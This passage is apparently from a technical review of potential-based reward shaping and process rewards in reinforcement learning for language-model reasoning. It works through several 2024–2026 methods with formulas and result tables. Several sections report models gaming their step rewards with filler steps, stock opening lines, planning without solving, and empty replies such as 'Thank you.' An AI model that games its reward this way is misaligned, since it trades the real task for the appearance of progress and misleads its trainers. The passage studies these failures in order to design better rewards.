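because the probabilities of the possible steps always add up to 1. The potential is thus a baseline, as Gupta and colleagues had shown for policy gradients in general in 2023. On average it favours no step and no answer, whether the process reward model is excellent or useless.

Shaping can still change the noise. Suppose 80% of completions from a state succeed. Without shaping, the update multiplies a completion's direction by 1 if it succeeds and by 0 if it fails, so the mean square of the multiplier is 0.8. With Φ = 0.8, the multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8, and the mean square drops to 0.16. A wrong potential can have the opposite effect. If only 20% of completions succeed and the potential is still 0.8, the mean square rises from 0.2 to 0.52.

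The argument holds for any value of Φ, so a designer can retrain the process reward model between batches of responses without biasing the updates. A moving potential can leave misleading, out-of-date entries in a Q-table, but a learner that uses only complete returns avoids this problem because it stores no values. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models use complete returns and that most have no learned value function.

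### Returns that are cut short, weighted or pooled

The potential can influence what the model learns if the return is incomplete. For example, if the program credits each step with the outcome reward and its own change in potential, but not with later changes, the multiplier is R + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ). Because Φ(sₜ₊₁) depends on the step the model has just written, training favours steps that raise the potential, whether or not the increase is deserved.

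Other learners give later terms less weight, multiplying them by powers of a number λ between 0 and 1. The shaping terms then add up to

−Φ(sₜ) + (1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + λΦ(sₜ₊₂) + λ²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …].

With λ = 1, only the baseline remains. With λ = 0.9, the first step of the five-step solution has a shaping total of 0.3 − 0.9⁴ × 0.8 = −0.22, and the first step of the ten-step solution has 0.3 − 0.9⁹ × 0.8 = −0.01. Padding gains about 0.21 because it postpones the loss at the end. It also postpones the outcome reward, which lowers the model's total by the same 0.21 on average if the true chance of success is 0.8. If the score is higher than the true chance, padding produces a net gain. Such learners normally also use a value estimate, which removes the effect once the estimate is accurate.

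Many language-model pipelines combine all the rewards for a response into one number. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's total reward with the group's average. Every total contains the same −Φ(s₀), so subtracting the average removes it, and the shaping doesn't even reduce the noise.

### Progress as another model measures it

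Setlur and colleagues wanted step rewards that change what the model learns. They cite the 1999 theorem as their starting point and define a step's reward as the change it makes in the chance of a right answer. The chance, however, is that of a second policy, which they call the prover. A step is good if the prover is more likely to finish the problem after it than before it. The update multiplies the direction for each step by

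Qᵖ(s, a) + αAᵐ(s, a),

where Qᵖ is the chance of success of the model in training, Aᵐ is the change in the prover's chance of success, and α is a weight.

The choice of prover matters because a model that serves as its own prover learns nothing new from the step rewards. Setlur and colleagues say its update is the same as with the outcome reward alone, though by their formula it is 1 + α times as large, in the same direction.

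A different prover helps only because each step is credited with its own change and not the later ones. At the end of a response, the prover's chance of success is 1 or 0, equal to the outcome reward R. If a step were also credited with all the later changes, the total would be R minus the prover's chance of success at that step, which adds only more outcome reward and another baseline. Leaving out the later changes lets the prover's chances of success influence the update, but it gives up the guarantee. Suppose the model in training succeeds 60% of the time after step X and 50% after step Y, while the prover succeeds 30% and 50% of the time. With α = 3, the value Setlur and colleagues used for their larger model, X scores 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and Y scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the update favours Y, the worse step for the model in training.

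Their theorem allows for this. The improvement it guarantees per update grows with the variation in the prover's judgements of the steps the model writes, and shrinks when the two policies disagree too strongly. A very strong prover is a poor choice because it succeeds after almost any step. Their standard example is a prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 20% after another, a prover with K = 4 succeeds 34% and 59% of the time, which separates the steps much better. With K = 32, the rates are 97% and 99.9%, which are almost the same.

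Setlur and colleagues tested the method on competition problems from the MATH dataset, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They trained a verifier in advance to predict the prover's progress and kept it fixed, so the potential was static. The models ended up over 7% more accurate than those trained on outcome reward alone, and the smaller one reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, although the models in training soon surpassed it. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would help further, but did not test this.

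In another experiment they rewarded each step with the prover's chance of success after the step, instead of the change in that chance. The two rewards differ only by a baseline, the prover's chance before the step, so they are equivalent in an idealised update that considers every possible step. In several real training runs with the raw chance, the model learned to begin every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never recovered. The prover could still solve the problem after this line, so the line earned a positive reward, whereas the change in the prover's chance is about zero there. A baseline has no effect on average, but it can determine whether training works when only a few samples are drawn from each state.

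### Scores that the model learned to exploit

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed the padding problem directly. They trained Alibaba's small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with an outcome reward plus the sum of step scores. The scores came from a process reward model trained on automatic labels, which marked a step as correct if any of eight completions from it reached the right answer.

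The language model learned to write many short steps with no content, such as "Step nothing", and eventually single words and emoji. One response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence had a return of 146.42. The filler steps scored low, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the printed excerpt, but all the scores were positive, so each step added to the total.

Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so no step can earn a positive reward and extra steps can only cost something. The second, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

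rₖ = score(k) − score(k + 1).

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step earns only the outcome reward. The table gives accuracy on MATH, first when the model always picks its most probable next token and then when it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

| Reward in training | Most probable token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
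| Outcome reward only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus one learned score per solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Plus sum of step scores, after the first of five passes | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

A learned score for the whole solution did not help, probably because the program could already check the answer. Normalising the step scores only delayed the failure. Accuracy was 29.66% after the second pass and 12.36% after the fifth.

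Delta is potential-based shaping with a potential over actions, Φ(s, a) = −score. The remainder after the shaping rewards are summed therefore differs between actions, as it did in the 2015 advice method. Gao and colleagues prove that the return from step k is the outcome reward plus that step's own score. Later scores cancel, so padding cannot raise the return, but the step's own score stays in the update and isn't a baseline. The program subtracts each score from the previous step's reward, so the subtraction never lowers the return of the step that received the score.

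This means the process reward model can mislead training to some extent. Gao and colleagues weighted the outcome reward five times as heavily as the step scores, so a step that scores 0.6 higher than another has the higher expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 12 percentage points.

Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding Clip and Delta together changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with outcome reward alone when the models always chose the most probable token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when they sampled randomly. These gains are far smaller than those of Setlur and colleagues, who gave the step term three to five times the weight of the outcome term. The two groups also used different models and step labels, so their results do not show which form of step reward is better.

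### Step rewards inferred from outcomes

Both of those methods trained the process reward model before reinforcement learning and then kept it fixed. In 2025, PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) instead updated its process reward model throughout reinforcement learning, using only labels for right and wrong answers.

It builds on an idea in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model, and it is compared token by token with a fixed reference model. The reward for a token is

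β log [p(token) / q(token)],

where p is the probability under the reward model, q is the probability under the reference model, and β is a scale. Training adjusts the reward model until the sum of these rewards over a response predicts whether the answer is right. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token earns 0.69β. A filler token that both consider equally likely earns nothing. Adding labels for individual steps brought no further improvement in the 2024 experiments.

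According to Hugging Face's *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, the card for a model trained this way, the policy and the reward model start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy writes solutions, and the reward model and an answer checker score them. The program updates the reward model on the checked answers, then combines both rewards to update the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that the program compares each response with the average of the other responses to the same prompt.

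*MT-RewardTree* (2025), a framework for machine translation, uses the same kind of reward and shows that the score at each step is the expected outcome reward, and so is analogous to a Q-value. Under this reading, the running total of token rewards is a potential that changes during training, and each token's reward is the change in potential at that token. The potential of the finished response is the reward model's estimate for the complete answer, not zero, so the return from any token is the outcome reward plus this estimate, minus a baseline. If the reward model overrates a wrong answer, the updates will favour that answer until retraining corrects the estimate.

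The results are positive but hard to attribute to the step rewards. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the PRIME model averaged 48.9% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for a model trained from the same base with only outcome rewards and 39.5% for the base model. The two trained models came from different groups that used different recipes.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for outcomes that are either right or wrong. Its own method learns a reward for each of an agent's actions by comparing pairs of attempts at the same task, so that the better attempt gets the higher total reward. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that token rewards like PRIME's often generalise poorly, because spreading one outcome over many tokens produces a noisy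 signal.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues drop the sum. People who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions usually rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Their method, PURE, applies the same rule in training. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero.

With scores of 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.7, for instance, the first three steps have a return of −0.5 and the fourth has a return of 0. Padding with extra steps no longer raises the return, since five steps at 0.8 and ten steps at 0.8 both have a minimum of 0.8. The only change to the program is to multiply each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others, before adding up the results as usual.

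Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used about 8,000 problems from MATH. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and average accuracy over the five benchmarks had dropped to about 30% by step 80. The process reward model gave negative scores to wrong steps and positive scores to general planning, so the language model learned to plan and never attempt a solution, which is a different failure from the one Gao and colleagues saw. The table gives average accuracy for PURE, where "both" means that the program also checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

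| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Worst-step reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with step rewards reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. The lead in final accuracy is less certain. The five scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the worst-step reward average 48.3%, not the reported 49.3%, so one of the figures must be a misprint, and the lead over outcome rewards may not exist. The combined method's 53.3% average depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60% for outcome rewards. Over the other four benchmarks, the combined method averaged 46.0% and outcome rewards 45.3%. All the figures come from the best saved version of each model.

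The worst-step rule is a new objective and isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A wrong solution whose weakest step scores 0.7 gets a higher reward than a correct one whose weakest step scores 0.6. Without answer checks, the model still learned to exploit the scores. At about training step 270, its step rewards rose while its accuracy fell sharply, because it was replying with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text so far, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Checking a tenth of the answers prevented this.

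Cheng and colleagues compared the worst-step rule with summed scores but not with changes in score. If the step rewards were changes in score and the terminal potential were zero, "Thank you." would earn the same total step reward as any other reply to that prompt, and only the outcome reward would distinguish it from a right answer.

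## 2026: potential-based training of reasoning models and agents

Four papers from 2026 use potential-based shaping to train language models or agents. In three of them, the step rewards change what the model learns to prefer, although two of these claim that the optimal policy stays the same. The fourth uses a potential as an experimental control and keeps the guarantee that shaping does not change the optimal policy.

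### Paying for progress and charging for length

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan et al., 2026) divides each solution to a maths problem into segments and rewards each segment for the progress it makes. It cuts the text where the model was unsure what to write next, which gives 8 segments for small models and 16 for a larger one. At each cut, it has the model answer immediately eight times, with a limit of about 16 tokens per answer. The potential is the share of these answers that are correct. The answers come from the model in training, so the potential changes as the model learns.

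The policy-gradient update for segment k uses the multiplier

R + 0.3 × [γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)],

where R is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The discount depends on the segment's length Lₖ in tokens:

γₖ = max(0.9, 1 − 0.1 × Lₖ/L_ref).

The designer sets the reference length L_ref by hand. A very short segment has a discount close to 1, and any segment of at least L_ref tokens has a discount of 0.9. Within a segment, the program gives more credit to the tokens where the model was least certain.

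The table shows the term in square brackets for a few segments.

| Potential before and after | Very short segment, γ = 1 | Long segment, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.163 |
| 0.875 to 0.875 | 0 | −0.088 |

The length penalty is small while the model cannot yet answer correctly and larger once it can. Ai and colleagues intend this to let the model think freely at the start of a hard problem and stop once it has the answer.

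They trained three models for 360 updates and compared the results with GRPO on outcome reward alone and with Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), a 2025 method that also uses forced answers as potentials. The table gives average accuracy and response length over five maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO, outcome reward | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
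| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

SHAPE was 2.6 to 3.8 points more accurate than GRPO and used 23 to 32% fewer tokens. Some of the saving came from hard problems on which the GRPO models wrote until they hit the 32,768-token limit, which the SHAPE models rarely did. The gains carried over to graduate-level science questions and programming problems, which were not part of the training. The averages cover about a thousand sampled answers per benchmark, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the variation between training runs.

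When the lowest allowed discount was 0.7 instead of 0.9, responses on two competition benchmarks were over a quarter shorter and performance collapsed. Ai and colleagues point out that at a discount of 0.7, a long segment that raises the potential from 0.625 to 0.875 earns −0.013, so the model is penalized despite making progress. An equally long segment with no progress would earn even less, −0.19, but a very short one with no progress earns about zero, so the model does better by barely thinking.

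### What the length discount gives up

Ai and colleagues write that a variable discount "theoretically alters the original policy". Their discount differs from the outcome reward's discount of 1 and depends on the segment that the update evaluates.

SHAPE also departs from potential-based shaping in a way that the paper doesn't mention and that would remain even if γₖ were always 1. Like the method of Setlur and colleagues, it credits each segment with its own change in potential but not with later changes. For example, a short guess that raises the forced-answer potential from 0 to 0.5 and is right 50% of the time has an average multiplier of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. Setting up an equation, which leaves the potential at 0 but leads to a right answer 60% of the time, has an average multiplier of only 0.6.

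Ai and colleagues prove a property they call task consistency in place of policy invariance. If the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5, every correct solution has a higher total reward than every incorrect one, so a short wrong answer cannot beat a long right one. But a model chooses between ways of working that succeed with different probabilities, and a less reliable way may still win. If two segments both lead to a potential of 0.8, and one is very short while the other is long, the long one loses 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024. It therefore has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 2.4 percentage points before the update favours it.

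That may be worthwhile for anyone who pays for tokens. However, the experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from penalizing length, because no ablation fixes γₖ at 1 to isolate the effect of rewarding progress.

### Distance to a right answer

*Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces LaPha, a method that takes the potential from the model's internal activations. LaPha trains a model that solves maths problems in steps and can run Python code as it works. For each problem, LaPha builds a tree of partial solutions with Monte Carlo tree search, which expands the most promising branches first. A checker then marks the finished solutions as right or wrong.

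The program turns the model's activations at each node into a point in space, with the prompt at the centre. It measures two distances for the node, d_root to the prompt and d_goal to the nearest solution that the checker marked as right. The potential is

V = d_root/(d_root + d_goal),

which is 0 at the prompt and 1 at a right answer. The distances are those of hyperbolic geometry, in which the amount of room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A branching tree needs that much room, and in ordinary geometry its deep branches crowd together.

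The reward for a step from node i to node j is V(j) − V(i). The training algorithm is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO needs one reward per solution, so the program aggregates the step rewards along the path. If it adds them up, the intermediate potentials cancel and the prompt contributes zero, leaving the potential of the finished solution. That potential is 1 for a correct solution and between 0 and 1 for a wrong one, depending on how close its activations are to those of a correct solution.

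Xia and colleagues say that differences in potential preserve the optimal policy, citing the 1999 and 2012 results among others. That guarantee requires a terminal potential of zero, but LaPha uses the terminal potential as its outcome reward. Setting it to zero would give every solution a total of 0, apart from optional bonuses for correct formatting, and leave nothing to learn from.

That reward can favour a less accurate model. Suppose model X is right half the time and its wrong solutions score 0.75 on average, while model Y is right 60% of the time and its wrong solutions score 0.3. X averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875, and Y averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

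The table shows accuracy for one starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no tools | 3.3% | 10.0% | 31.0% | 66.0% |
| Starting model, with tools | 23.3% | 13.3% | 41.3% | 73.8% |
| DAPO (outcome reward), no tools | 20.0% | 14.4% | 42.7% | 76.0% |
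| ToRL, with tools | 26.7% | 26.7% | 44.0% | 77.8% |
| LaPha, with tools | 30.0% | 26.7% | 38.0% | 79.6% |
| LaPha, with tools and search | 56.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 88.2% |

Much of the rise from 66.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500 that the abstract emphasises comes from tools and search. The starting model already reaches 73.8% when it can run code, and the 88.2% was reached with 128 search simulations per problem at test time. The outcome-reward run with DAPO is not a fair comparison either, because it had no tools. ToRL, an earlier method that also uses tools, is a closer comparison. LaPha without search beats ToRL on two of the four benchmarks, ties on one and does worse on OlympiadBench, where it also scores below the starting model with tools. Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to training problems whose answers are all whole numbers.

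To test the geometry, they trained the same model with ordinary straight-line distances, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 70.5%. Accuracy was 77.4% with a reward of 1 for every step that lies on the way to some correct solution. Neither comparison uses plain outcome reward. The second gives longer correct solutions more reward than shorter ones, and also rewards wrong solutions that begin like correct ones.

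If the step rewards cancel, any benefit from the intermediate potentials must come from another part of the method. The program also trains a small extra output, the value head, to predict V at every node, and uses these predictions to guide the search at test time. Average accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.4% when the value head's training could also adjust the rest of the model, and 67.2% when it could not. So the intermediate potentials appear to help as prediction targets, a use in which policy invariance is not at issue.

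### A bonus for good reasoning

A checker gives the same reward to a clear proof and a rambling one if both reach the right answer. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter thinking reward model to tell them apart. A larger language model compared pairs of solutions with right final answers, judging the efficiency and soundness of both the overall structure and the individual steps. The reward model learned to score solutions by training on 103,000 of these comparisons, and it agreed with the labels on 88.6% of held-out pairs.

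During GRPO training, the reward for a whole response is

r = r_v × (0.8 + 0.2 × σ(score)),

where r_v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and σ squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1. A wrong answer always earns 0, and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1.

| Starting model | Science and reasoning, outcome only | With thinking reward | Maths, outcome only | With thinking reward |
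|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9% | 31.1% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9% | 31.8% | 20.4% | 24.2% |

Each figure is an average over five benchmarks. The gains were 2.0 to 3.9 points across all six comparisons, and the extra model added only about a tenth to the training cost. These results are cleaner evidence than LaPha's because the compared runs differ only in the reward.

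Zhang and colleagues' theoretical claim, that their reward preserves the set of optimal policies, is harder to accept. They derive the reward from a potential equal to the model's score for the text so far if the final answer is right, and zero otherwise. With the prompt's score set to zero, the changes in this potential add up to the score of the finished response. This sum is the bonus they wanted, but the theorem requires it to be zero. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be right, which is not yet determined when the model writes an early token. Their proof treats the potential as a function of the current text alone and leaves out the end of the episode.

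Part of the claim holds even without potentials. A model that could write any text would do best by writing a right answer with the highest possible score, which is also optimal under the original reward. However, many other right answers that were equally good under the original reward are now worse, so the set of optimal policies has shrunk.

When a model cannot be sure of the answer, the bonus can also give a less accurate policy a higher reward. A policy that is right 90% of the time with σ(score) at 0.1 gets an average reward of 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738, while one that is right 80% of the time with σ(score) at 0.9 gets 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. The policy with the highest reward still has at least 80% of the best possible accuracy, because the most accurate policy gets at least 0.8 times its accuracy and no policy gets more than its own accuracy. Accuracy rose in these benchmarks, so the trade-off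 did not show up.

### A task with a known best policy

Nobody knows the best policy for writing maths solutions, so none of these three experiments can show directly whether a step reward has changed it. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) uses a task small enough to solve exactly. An agent must name a hidden target. It can first call tools, each of which returns a clue of known reliability at a known cost. A right answer earns δ^C, where C is the total cost of the calls and δ is a discount, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The tools, costs and limits vary from episode to episode, so the agent cannot memorise a fixed sequence of calls.

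The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it learns from rewards alone. Wu and colleagues compared three rewards:

- outcome reward for the final answer only;
- a one-step process reward, which scores how much each call immediately improves the agent's certainty, less the cost of the call;
- outcome reward plus potential-based shaping, with a deliberate disturbance in the step rewards.

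The one-step reward can miss the value of tool calls that help only in combination. For example, suppose there are two possible targets with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a tool that points to the right one 65% of the time. One clue cannot change the agent's best guess, because even if it points to the less likely target, the other is still ahead by 0.245 to 0.195 before rescaling. A reward based only on the chance of answering correctly after the next call therefore gives the tool no value. With two clues, the agent can change its guess if both point to the less likely target, which raises its overall chance of a right answer from 70% to 74.1%. If the penalty per call is small enough, the best policy is to start gathering clues.

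Wu and colleagues then measured which of four known strategies each trained agent resembled most, averaging over five training runs. Agents trained with outcome reward most resembled the optimal strategy, while those trained with the one-step reward most resembled a strategy that looks only one call ahead. Agents trained with potential-based shaping also most resembled the optimal strategy, even though the disturbance had altered the individual step rewards. These results don't show whether shaping sped up learning.

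The shaping reward for turn t is γΦₜ₊₁(hₜ) − Φₜ(hₜ₋₁), where h is the full record of the interaction so far. The discount γ matches the task's discount, the terminal potential is zero, and the potential depends only on what happened before the agent acts.

A further experiment credited each action for its own progress plus later progress, and varied the weight on later progress. With no weight on it, the best actions were those of the strategy that looks one call ahead. With full weight, the total equals the outcome reward plus a term that is the same for every action. The agents switched from the short-sighted strategy to the optimal one at a weight between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.95, no wrong action earned more than the correct one in any of the test situations. A step reward can thus be harmless without fully cancelling out, but finding a sufficient weight required knowing the best policy.

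SHAPE gives a segment no credit for later changes in potential, but its outcome term is larger than its progress term, which should offset some of this short-sightedness. Wu and colleagues found the same difference between outcome and one-step rewards in a pretrained language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but did not train it with potential-based shaping. They note that their experiments use small tasks and hand-written scoring rules, so the results don't show what happens when a learned model scores the steps.

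### Checking the four methods

The table sets the methods against the conditions for policy invariance.

| | SHAPE | LaPha | Thinking reward model | Wu and colleagues' control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount matches the return | No, it varies with length | Yes, there is none | Yes, in the proof | Yes |
| Terminal potential is zero | No | No, it is 1 for a right answer | No, it is the bonus | Yes |
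| Potential ignores the action being scored | Yes, but the discount does not | No, it depends on which solutions turn out right | No, it depends on the final answer | Yes |
| One version of the potential within a batch | Yes | Yes, for each search tree | Yes, the scoring model is fixed | Yes |
| Optimal policy guaranteed | No | No | No | Yes |
| What the researchers say | The policy may change | It stays the same | It stays the same | It stays the same |

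The guarantee fails in SHAPE and LaPha because of how they treat the end of the response, how they discount, or what credit they leave out. It would fail in the same way if the potentials never changed. The potentials do change during training, but each program computes one set for a given group of solutions and uses it throughout.

The obvious fixes would also remove the intended effect. Setting the terminal potential to zero would eliminate the thinking reward model's bonus. If SHAPE used a discount of 1, credited each segment with every later change in potential and set the terminal potential to zero, its progress term would become a baseline and would no longer favour any segment.

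### Why exact invariance cannot teach brevity

A correct solution earns an outcome reward of 1 whether it takes 4,000 tokens or 8,000. Shaping that meets all the conditions subtracts the same amount in both cases, so the total rewards stay equal. It may help the model find correct solutions sooner, but it can't train the model to prefer shorter ones.

The second theorem of Zhang and colleagues, a bound much like that of Setlur and colleagues, unintentionally supports the same point. The improvement it guarantees grows with how strongly the thinking reward distinguishes between possible next steps. An exactly invariant shaping reward does not favor any step over another once the program counts all later rewards, so both terms of the bound are zero. The thinking reward can help in the way the theorem describes only because it adds a preference that the outcome reward lacks.

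This account does not explain well why MRT models wrote 14 to 24% fewer tokens than GRPO models. Ai and colleagues describe MRT as multiplying the update for each segment by R + α(R − Φ(sₖ)), where Φ(sₖ) is the potential before the model writes the segment. This is a baseline plus a slightly larger outcome reward, so on average it should not favour short solutions. The baseline may have mattered because the updates were few and noisy, as in Setlur and colleagues' runs with the raw chance of success, or the implementation may differ from the formula.

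For the same reason, their criticism of MRT seems too strong. They argue that it rewards a model for deliberately getting into difficulty and then recovering, and they observed occasional late rises in the share of segments that lowered the potential. But the larger bonus that follows such a segment goes only to later segments, for which the potential is already fixed.

A designer who wants shorter solutions can include that preference in the task reward. Wu and colleagues do this with δ^C, which makes a right answer worth less after expensive calls. Their shaping then preserves a best policy that already takes cost into account. For maths solutions, the reward could be R minus 0.01 for every thousand tokens. Writing an extra 4,000 tokens would then lower the reward by 0.04, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than four percentage points. A potential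 for this task would estimate the chance of success minus the expected penalty for the remaining tokens.

A plain length penalty is fixed per token in advance. In SHAPE, the penalty depends on the potential and on where the program splits the text. A varying penalty may work better because it leaves the model free to explore before it has an answer. Ai and colleagues' main comparison does not include outcome reward with a plain length penalty, so it can't show whether varying the penalty helps.
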